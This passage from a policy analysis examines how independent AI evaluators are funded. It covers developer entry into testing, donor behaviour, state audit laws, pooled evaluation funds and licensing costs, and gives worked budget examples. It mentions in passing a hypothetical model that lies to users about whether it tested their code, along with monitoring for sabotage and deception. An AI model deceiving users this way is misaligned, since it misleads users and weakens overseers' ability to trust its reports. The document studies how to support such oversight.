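The second premise, that the developer's product is cheaper, is nearly always true of the list price and mostly true of the full cost. A developer can give away software because it earns money when customers run their tests on its models, or it can include testing in a platform that they already pay for. It also pays only for computing, not API prices, when it tests its own models. It loses that advantage when it tests rivals' models, and customers still need someone to run free software.

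Whether buyers will pay for neutrality depends on what they stand to lose. If a fault that the developer failed to report would cost a bank $1 million, a $40,000 annual subscription to an independent record is worth buying only if it has more than a 4% chance each year of catching such a fault. A bank that trusts the developer will estimate a lower chance and read the developer's free record instead.

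Promptfoo's users seem not to have left in large numbers after the sale, which suggests that they did not value neutrality much. But they can read Promptfoo's code to check whether it treats Claude unfairly. A client who buys an evaluator's judgement can't inspect it in the same way, and so has more reason to care who employs the evaluator. Promptfoo is therefore good evidence that buyers will accept a tool from an interested party, but not that they would accept its judgement. The third premise remains unproved for evaluators who sell judgement, which is the case that matters most.

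The premise about staff is the most convincing, because it applies even to evaluators that sell nothing. If half of the $400 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest were spent on staff at $200,000 each, it would pay for 1,000 people, compared with about 35 at METR. The other evidence is individual cases rather than pay figures, such as the Humanloop team and the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. In the worked budget for monitoring 20 models, a 25% raise for five staff would add $250,000, or 11% of the total.

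Losing staff to large developers can hurt a small evaluator more than paying them more to stay, because a long record depends on someone who remembers why the evaluator worded a question in a certain way or changed a grader. However, higher pay will draw more people into the work over time, and some people leave developers for evaluators, as Tom Cunningham did when he moved from OpenAI to METR.

The argument that small evaluators will close holds for small companies that sell testing software and have no other income. For evaluators that sell or give away independent judgements, only the premise about staff is strong, and it isn't enough to show that they will close.

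### How entry could help

Established free tools could save small evaluators much of the cost of setting up benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting up one benchmark can take a week. At that rate, an evaluator that needs 20 benchmarks and pays an engineer $200,000 a year would spend about $77,000 on setup.

The saving comes with a risk if the tool's maker is also the company being evaluated. Developers know how their own tools work and could, even by accident, train a model to do well on them. Evaluators that share a tool also share its blind spots. If two evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a fault, and their methods fail independently, both will miss it 4% of the time. If they use the same tool and always miss the same faults, the figure is 20%. A sensible evaluator would use free software to run and store its tests but write its own questions.

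Neutrality may also become easier to sell once it is rare. AI Founders' *Your Agent-Ops Vendor Is Now Someone Else's Feature* (2026) argues that each acquisition leaves fewer independent suppliers, and that those remaining are likely targets for the next buyer but can now advertise their independence. The article is an opinion piece and gives no sales figures to show that customers will pay for independence.

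The same article reports that in November 2026 Meta bought Conductor, which engineers used to manage several coding agents at once. Users of its cloud service had 16 days before it shut down, though Meta gave refunds and promised to maintain the desktop version until early 2027. Conductor was not an evaluator, but if a monitoring service closed that quickly, its clients would have very little time to replace it before a gap appeared in their records.

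A founder who owns 20% of an evaluation company and sees a 5% chance of selling it for Fiddler's reported $400 million has an expected gain of $4 million, which is a good reason to start a company and accept a low salary for a few years. Investors may see it differently, since they also have to consider the companies that nobody buys. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) found that venture investment in similar start-ups fell after Google and Facebook made large acquisitions.

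Even if the prospect of a buyout attracts founders, it may not produce evaluators with long records. If four evaluators start each year and each sells itself after three years on average, twelve are independent at any one time. Almost none would stay independent long enough to publish a tenth year of results, even though the market would look healthy. Nonprofits such as METR have no shares to sell, so the prospect of a buyout gives no one a reason to found one.

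### Evidence from Amazon and Android

AI developers' entry into evaluation is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects. But economists have studied what happens when other platform owners start competing with the businesses that depend on them. Small evaluators depend on developers' APIs much as sellers depend on Amazon's website or app makers depend on Google's Android.

Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, examined more than 160,000 products that independent sellers offered on Amazon. Ten months later, Amazon had begun to sell about 3% of them itself. It favoured products that sold well and had good ratings, and tended to avoid those that took a seller a lot of effort to develop.

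They then compared the affected products with similar ones that Amazon had left alone. Shipping became cheaper and demand rose, so customers gained, but the independent sellers became less likely to expand their businesses on the site. If developers behave like Amazon, they will enter the popular parts of evaluation, such as security testing for businesses, and leave slow or awkward work to others. Keeping a ten-year record of sabotage tests looks fairly safe from competition, mostly because it brings in little money.

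The threat of entry can affect small firms before entry happens. *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) compares Android apps in markets that Google seemed likely to enter with apps that faced no such threat. Developers updated the threatened apps less and raised their prices, and they cut back further when Google did enter. But they shifted some of their effort to new apps and to ones that Google did not threaten. Many of the existing apps were also similar, so some of the lost work may have been duplication.

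An evaluator could respond to a large developer's entry by dropping its general jailbreak tests and moving to tests that no developer offers. This would increase the variety of tests but would harm continuity if the dropped tests were the ones with several years of results.

*Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2018) reached a more encouraging result. It used a panel of 6,620 apps to compare Android photography apps with similar apps that were not affected by Google's launch of Google Photos in 2015. Major updates became 9.6% more likely for the photography apps. The paper attributed this to the launch making people more interested in photography apps generally, not to a race to keep up with Google. Larger developers with a wider range of apps benefited most.

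All three studies compare affected products with unaffected ones, which is much better than only observing what happened after entry. But none is an experiment. Amazon and Google chose which markets to enter, and those markets might have developed differently from the others anyway. Zhu and Liu also followed products for only ten months, which is too short to show whether sellers eventually recovered.

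The conditions differed between the two Android studies, so their findings do not necessarily conflict. The attention a large entrant attracts helps small firms when many potential customers had not considered buying before. Evaluation could be such a market, since a company that first hears of red teaming from OpenAI may then look for an outside evaluator. The finding about size is less encouraging for an evaluator with five staff.

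The analogy fails because an independent evaluator judges the large developer's product, while a small photography app does not judge Google's. A person who switches to Google Photos still gets a photography app. A company that switches from an independent evaluator to a developer's own tests may get something that costs less and looks the same but is less trustworthy. The studies measured prices, updates and sales, which would not capture that loss, so an evaluation market could do well on all three and still produce very few independent findings.

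### Whether donors give less

Developers can also displace grants if donors conclude that someone else is now paying. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) modelled this effect in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*. In their model, a donor divides wealth w between private spending and a gift g to a public good, and cares about the total the good receives from everyone. If others give O, the total is G = g + O.

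Every dollar from others makes the donor better off, as if it were extra wealth that happened to be in the public good already. The donor therefore acts as though there were w + O to divide. If the donor would like a share a of that sum to go to the public good, the gift is

g = a(w + O) − O

or zero, if this comes out negative. Take a donor with $10 million who would like 30% to go to monitoring. When others give $1 million, the donor gives 0.3 × $11 million − $1 million, or $2.3 million, and the total is $3.3 million. If a developer then adds $1 million, the donor gives only $1.6 million. The total rises to $3.6 million, so the developer's $1 million has added just $300,000.

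The effect is stronger with more donors, because each one responds to the developer and to the others. With five such donors, the extra $1 million would raise the total by only about $79,000.

The paper's best-known result is that moving money between donors does not change total funding. If a government taxed the single donor $1 million and gave it to evaluators, the donor would have $9 million left and others would be giving $2 million. The sum is still $11 million, so total funding stays at $3.3 million and the donor's gift falls by exactly the amount of the tax. This holds as long as the tax is no larger than the original gift. A developer's money does not come from the donor, so it displaces only part of the gift.

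Andreoni and Payne (2011) studied more than 8,000 American charities and found that a government grant reduced private donations by about 75% of the grant's value. Most of this drop happened because charities with a grant put less effort into fundraising, not because donors lost interest. An evaluator can avoid much of that loss by continuing to seek grants when a developer offers it free tokens or tools.

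The model also assumes that a dollar does the same good whoever gives it. A donor who wants independent monitoring would not count $1 million of a developer's own testing as $1 million towards that goal, and might give more to balance it. METR raised its $71 million in commitments in the same year that OpenAI bought Promptfoo and Anthropic engaged Accenture, so donors have evidently not decided that developers' spending is enough. The risk is greater for evaluators whose work resembles what developers already pay for, such as general tests of jailbreak resistance.

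### One evaluator's accounts

A hypothetical evaluator spends $3 million a year, earns $2 million from sales and receives $1.5 million in grants, leaving a surplus of $0.5 million. If a developer then offers a free product and the evaluator loses 40% of its sales, or $0.8 million, its income falls to $2.7 million and it runs a deficit of $0.3 million.

If the developer's free tools cut the evaluator's costs by 15%, the evaluator saves $0.45 million and has a surplus of $0.15 million. The table then adds a 10% rise in salaries, which make up $1.8 million of the remaining costs, followed by a 10% reduction in donors' grants.

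| Situation | Costs | Sales | Grants | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the developer enters | $3.00 million | $2.00 million | $1.50 million | +$0.50 million |
| Sales fall by 40% | $3.00 million | $1.20 million | $1.50 million | −$0.30 million |
| Free tools cut costs by 15% | $2.55 million | $1.20 million | $1.50 million | +$0.15 million |
| Salaries rise by 10% | $2.73 million | $1.20 million | $1.50 million | −$0.03 million |
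| Grants fall by 10% | $2.73 million | $1.20 million | $1.35 million | −$0.18 million |

Without the free tools, the evaluator can lose 25% of its sales before it runs a deficit, compared with 47.5% with them if salaries and grants stay the same. But the 15% saving this assumes is optimistic for many evaluators. Salaries and API fees make up most of the cost of monitoring, and a free program reduces the fees only if it needs fewer runs. To save $0.45 million, the evaluator would have to cut more than two engineering jobs at $200,000 each. An evaluator that had been building all its own software might manage this, but one that already used free software would save almost nothing.

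The mix of income matters as much as the savings. An evaluator with the same $3 million in costs but $3.5 million in grants and no sales would lose no income when the developer released its free product. The 10% rise in salaries would cost it $0.18 million, which its surplus would cover. An evaluator with $3.5 million in sales and no grants would lose $1.4 million of income and would still be $0.45 million short after the 15% saving.

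The evaluator in the table could also close its final deficit of $0.18 million by monitoring fewer models. Running a $5,000 battery of tests on a model every month costs $60,000 a year, so it would have to drop three models. It would probably drop the three that its remaining customers used least, which would leave permanent gaps in the records of any that were closed models.

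## Whether legal mandates and pooled funds would solve the problem

A government can create demand for outside evaluators by requiring developers to hire them, and Illinois has passed such a requirement. It can also have developers pay into a pooled fund without letting them choose who does the evaluations, but nobody has yet set up a fund like this for AI.

### What the laws require

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that trained all its models with less computing would be exempt, however capable the models were.

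From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these companies to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor checks whether the company has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks and followed it, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test a model. The plan must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess risks, but the act sets no schedule for those assessments. Between audits, the company reports serious incidents and summarises its own assessments of the risks from using its models internally, and it pays no outsider for either task.

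The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although the payment can't depend on the findings. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, but the act doesn't define "financial interest". Accenture could probably audit Anthropic if the term means only shares, but would be ineligible if it includes the income Accenture earns by helping clients use Claude.

California's law is much weaker. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9. The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs), evaluators that the state designates as competent and independent. Developers do not have to hire one. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), also lets an IVO accept fees at market rates from the company it assesses.

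A developer might still want an assessment, because a court can consider it as evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. Suppose a developer sees a 2% chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit, which is an expected loss of $10 million. If it thinks a good assessment would cut that expected loss by a tenth, the assessment is worth up to $1 million to the developer.

Connecticut's pilot is voluntary for developers too, but it comes closest to continuous monitoring. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), an evaluator that wants to take part must explain how it will keep checking that models meet its safety targets. The pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The state's consumer protection department must run it "within available appropriations", meaning without a dedicated budget, so the ongoing checks would presumably depend on fees from the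 companies that volunteer.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, has the strictest schedule. The version introduced in July would require very large developers to get an assessment of catastrophic risks every six months from an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Department of Commerce (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Transformer reported in December that a revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, and that the bill had not become law.

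In Europe, the legal duty depends on the product. The law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to show compliance and monitor the systems after release. The Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, but it is not specifically about AI. For general-purpose models, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points to the AI Act's code of practice, which sets out when a developer needs an independent assessment. Signing the code is voluntary.

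| Law or bill | Status | Requires outside evaluation? | How often? | Pays for outside monitoring in between? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Yes, an audit of compliance | Every year from 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | No | No schedule | No |
| Connecticut pilot | Signed June 2026 | No | Each evaluator proposes its own checks | No dedicated budget |
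| Federal FRONTIER Act | Not law | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Every six months in the July version | No separate payment in Kalkar and colleagues' account |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | AI Act in force; code voluntary | In some situations | Depends on the situation | No; providers monitor their own systems |

### What a yearly audit would miss

If a model's behaviour becomes worse on a random day, a yearly test will catch the change after six months on average, a twice-yearly test after three months, and a monthly test after about two weeks. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between leading developers' model releases at about two months, so a company could release six models between yearly audits.

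The Illinois audit might not catch the change. If a model started lying to users about whether it had tested their code, the auditor could still truthfully report that the company had followed its plan for catastrophic risks.

A mandate also does little to make auditors independent if the developer still chooses them. The Gujarat pollution audits were compulsory, and the government had designated the credit rating agencies, as Kalkar and colleagues note, but both still produced lenient assessments.

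The penalties in Illinois may be too small to make companies comply if audits are expensive. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If each missed audit counted as one violation, skipping five would cost at most $13 million. Five audits at $2 million each would cost $10 million, so a company would save money by complying. At $10 million each, they would cost $50 million, and a company that cared only about money would pay the fines. Few large developers, however, would want the publicity of openly breaking a safety law.

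Mandatory audits could do harm if they have no consequences. Leicht warns in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that people become used to ignoring evaluations when companies release their models regardless of the results. The essay was written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, before any of these American laws. Illinois avoids part of this problem because it can fine a company that breaks its own plan, but it doesn't require the company to act on an auditor's recommendations.

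A mandate would benefit evaluators mainly by giving them steady income. If eight developers each had to pay $2 million for an annual audit, they would spend $16 million every year. An evaluator could use its audit profits to pay for monitoring, but at a 20% margin, the 20-model programme would use up the profits from six of the eight contracts. The evaluator would also have to compete for those contracts with large accounting and consulting firms, which have far more experience of auditing companies' internal controls.

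### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund that would take the choice of evaluator away from developers. Under their plan, a new law would make developers pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee would be higher for developers whose models are more complex or change more often, because evaluating them is expected to take more work.

A fund administrator would collect the money. The administrator would be part of the body that decides which evaluators qualify as IVOs, but would have its own governance, in which developers and evaluators would have no role. A publicly accountable body would approve its fees and budget, and an independent auditor would check its accounts every year.

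An IVO seeking work from the fund would submit a plan naming the question, model version, methods and evidence it needs. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject inadequate plans and compare the prices of the rest. Suppose three evaluators offer to monitor 20 models for $1.4 million, $2.2 million and $2.6 million a year. If the cheapest has too few staff to read its transcripts, the committee would reject it and choose between the other two. When several evaluators are good enough, the committee could also rotate the work among them. The developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

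The administrator would pay in stages, such as when the evaluator finishes collecting data, hands over its evidence and submits its final assessment. To be paid, the evaluator would have to use certified staff and either follow its plan or justify any changes. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward evaluators for them.

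This would remove most of an evaluator's reason to be lenient. In the earlier example, a harsh report had a 50% chance of costing an evaluator $10 million in future fees. If the developer had no say in who got the next contract, that chance should fall close to zero.

The fund would have five accounts. Kalkar and colleagues do not suggest how much each should get, so the amounts in the table are invented.

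| Account | What it would pay for | Share of a $20 million fund |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Evaluations, priced by the expertise and monitoring they need | $12 million |
| Protected reserve | Repeating evaluations, investigating incidents and retesting after fixes | $3 million |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Time-limited grants for training, proficiency tests and reusable methods | $2 million |
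| Public reporting | Compiling and publishing combined findings | $1 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, appeals and audits of the fund | $2 million |

The reserve is especially useful because neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat of the work. Monthly monitoring of 20 models produces 240 sets of results a year. Repeating a random tenth of them at $5,000 each would make careless or dishonest work much easier to catch, and would cost only $120,000 a year.

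The fund could pay for continuous monitoring, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that verification should continue after release because results go out of date. But some of their rules suit one-off projects better. A monitor never submits a final assessment, so the administrator would need to pay it at regular intervals, for example $550,000 each quarter for a $2.2 million programme. Rotating evaluators could also make results hard to compare over time if each new evaluator brought different tests. To prevent this, the fund could own the tests and have the old and new evaluators run them in parallel for a few months.

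The limits on publication are a bigger problem. The company and the oversight body would get the full findings, while the public would get only a short statement on each evaluation and anonymous, combined results. These limits are reasonable when an evaluator has seen trade secrets, but for tests of a public endpoint they would keep a useful record from other researchers for little reason. A contract for endpoint monitoring could require the evaluator to publish its transcripts once it retires the questions.

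The plan also covers access to evidence, which money alone can't secure. If a company refused to provide evidence, an arbitrator could make a binding decision. If the company still withheld the evidence, the evaluator could formally report that it had too little to judge the model, so the company would gain less by refusing. However, Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the necessary bodies don't exist yet or have no authority over AI evaluation. Until those bodies exist and have that authority, the plan gives an evaluator no way to force a company to cooperate.

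### Lessons from other industries

The main model for collecting the money is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. Public companies and broker-dealers must by law pay its fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. The fees pay for checking the auditors, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, so the PCAOB is not a precedent for a fund that assigns auditors. Illinois has a modest version of this fee arrangement, in which large developers share the state's cost of administering its act.

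Drug-review fees are closer to what Kalkar and colleagues want. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. A company can't take its drug to a more lenient reviewer, because the agency makes the decision itself. An AI fund would have to prevent this with private evaluators, which is harder because they compete for contracts and may want other work from developers.

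The Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution, gets its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee oversees its research and another reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors. A fund for AI monitoring could have one group choose which behaviour to monitor and another judge the quality of the work. The comparison is weaker for tests of a single company's model, because a bad result would hurt that company much more than a general finding about pollution hurts one carmaker.

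Meta created its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, without a new law requiring it. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, or about $21.7 million a year. The trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before anyone ends a contract. Meta therefore can't take back the money or dismiss a critical member on its own. But the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the company as the money runs down.

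A trust could work well for monitoring because the cost is small and fairly predictable. Ignoring inflation and investment returns, $22 million would pay for ten years of the 20-model programme. Anthropic expects to invest about nine times that much each year in building evaluation capacity, so a large developer could set up such a trust without waiting for a law. The developer would have to let the trustees choose the evaluator and publish whatever the evaluator found.

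### A levy on capital spending

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, such as spending on data centres and chips, to a shared fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. When they wrote in July 2025, leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so their contributions would range from $9.5 million to $50 million. The amounts would grow with the industry. A company that spent $200 billion in 2026, for example, would owe $100 million.

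The smallest of these contributions, $9.5 million, would cover the $2.2 million monitoring programme more than four times over, and the largest would cover it almost 23 times. Either sum could also pay for the tokens used in deeper investigations. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. The smallest contribution would buy enough credits for 23 such inquiries, and METR would no longer need to accept them from the company it was investigating.

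If one company spent $100 billion and four others spent $19 billion each, the fund would receive $88 million a year. Monitoring 20 models would cost one-fortieth of that, so a levy of 0.00125% would be enough for monitoring alone. The rest could pay for deeper evaluations, but it might be hard to spend well. If half went on staff at $200,000 each, it would pay for 220 people, more than six times METR's staff. A lower initial rate would make sense, with much of the early money spent on training staff.

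Capital spending is also an awkward basis for a levy. A developer that rents its computing from a cloud company may pay little, even if its models are among the most capable. The cloud company would pay more, but it would have to decide how much of each data centre counts as general-purpose AI and would have a reason to choose a low figure. A fee based on the work needed to evaluate a company's models, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, would avoid both problems.

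The income would also fall in a slump, while models already in use would still need monitoring. If capital spending halved, the $88 million fund would receive $44 million. That would easily cover basic monitoring, as long as the fund had not committed most of its money to other work.

### Could the companies capture the fund?

Evaluators paid from a pooled fund depend on the fund instead of on a single developer. If developers gained influence over the fund, they could weaken every evaluator at once. In the $88 million example fund, the largest company pays 57% of the money. If contributions were voluntary, as Koivula and Tlaie's plan seems to allow, that company could threaten to leave after a critical report. Other companies might also free ride on its contributions.

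A legal duty to pay would prevent companies from threatening to leave the fund, but they could still lobby for lower fees or a friendlier administrator. Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping companies out of the fund's governance entirely. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run it with advice from industry and civil society. The companies' advice could be valuable because they know their models best, but they should not choose the evaluators or set the evaluators' budgets.

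A pooled fund is harder to keep independent of evaluators than of AI companies. The field is so small and close-knit that a committee drawn from it might favour familiar people and ideas even if no company tried to influence it. Fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules would help, as would members from fields such as auditing and drug testing.

A fund may also leave a small evaluator with nowhere else to apply if the committee dislikes the evaluator's methods. Foundations could reduce this danger by continuing to pay for work the fund rejects, though some may stop giving once developers have to pay.

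Antitrust law is also a concern because it restricts agreements between competitors. If developers jointly decided which evaluators to hire and what to pay them, they could hold down prices or shut out a critic. They might also use their meetings to discuss when to release models. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent nonprofit would help with these concerns. A fund created by law should carry less risk, because a public body would approve the fees and the companies would have nothing to negotiate with each other.

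### Do evaluators lobby for their own market?

Leicht objects that many of the best-known evaluators share funders with supposedly independent policy groups that want governments to rely on evaluations. In effect, these groups campaign for their sister organisations' income. Leicht gives the example of Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while he was involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks later resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost some political support because of it.

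The same objection applies to the pooled fund. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the proposal, leads Humane Intelligence PBC, which Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes as an evaluation infrastructure startup. A compulsory fund could bring companies like Chowdhury's a lot of work. Fathom campaigns for IVOs, and Kalkar and colleagues use its survey as evidence that the public likes IVOs.

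These interests justify checking the proposal carefully, but they don't make it wrong. The people who know most about evaluation usually earn their living from it, and developers have a financial interest in the outcome too. According to Xinhua, OpenAI supported both California laws, while a software trade group opposed them because it feared that rules would differ from state to state. OpenAI's support is weak evidence that the laws are good, since neither requires it to undergo an evaluation.

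Leicht proposes separating evaluators from the campaign for evaluation. Evaluators would operate more like ordinary businesses, and governments or civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire them and decide what they test. If developers hired them instead, evaluators would have a strong incentive to please the developers. A pooled fund would suit the proposal much better, because the buyer would have no model to defend. Evaluators might still lobby for a larger fund, so legislators should get cost estimates from people who won't bid for the work.

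### What a licence costs a small evaluator

Licensing could drive out the small evaluators that a mandate is supposed to help. California's SB 813 requires applicants to document their qualifications, methods and metrics. Once designated, they must report every year and could lose their status over conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. The state has not published an estimate of what compliance will cost evaluators.

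Suppose staff time, security and insurance cost $300,000 a year. That is 30% of revenue for an evaluator that takes in $1 million and 0.6% for a firm that takes in $50 million. If both had a 20% profit margin before these costs, the small evaluator's $200,000 profit would become a $100,000 loss, while the large firm's profit would fall from $10 million to $9.7 million. An evaluator would need $6 million in revenue to keep these costs to 5% of it.

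Insurance may be one of the hardest costs to reduce. Fathom argues that evaluators face open-ended liability if a system that passed their tests later causes harm, and that this discourages new evaluators from starting. Insurers have little information for setting a price. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would help small evaluators but also protect careless ones. Capping damages and revoking licences for bad work would together give evaluators more reason to be careful than the draft's protection would.

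The costs could rise if every state required its own licence. If the $300,000 covered one state and each of four others added $50,000 in paperwork, the total would reach $500,000, or half the small evaluator's revenue. California's law requires the agency to align its rules with existing standards where practicable, and to accept reports prepared for similar requirements. If other states did the same, an evaluator could reuse most of its paperwork.

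Kalkar and colleagues would adjust the requirements to an evaluator's size. A small evaluator could write detailed protocols and declare its conflicts of interest instead of hiring a compliance team. It could qualify for one type of work, such as testing AI tutors, or join a group in which a larger organisation took responsibility for the whole evaluation. If these changes cut compliance costs to $75,000, the small evaluator would spend 7.5% of its revenue on them. Security rules for handling confidential material should not be relaxed, because a leak of model weights from an evaluator with five staff is as dangerous as a leak from one with 500.

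The fund's account for shared methods and new entrants could lower costs further. If ten small evaluators each needed a $100,000 set of security procedures and training materials, they would spend $1 million in total. A single grant could pay for one set for all ten. Kalkar and colleagues propose making the results of such grants available on equal terms, so large firms would also benefit, but the saving would matter far more to small ones.

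Many monitors of public endpoints may not need a licence. From 2029, California's second law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors only from audits that assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A researcher who buys API access, tests a model for deception and publishes the results is not doing that kind of audit. The greater risk to unlicensed evaluators is that customers and donors will come to regard the licence as proof of quality and stop paying for work by evaluators who lack one. To prevent this, the fund could open its grants to unlicensed evaluators. A $200,000 grant would pay for a new set of test questions, and the evaluator could cite a good record of results when it later applied for a licence.
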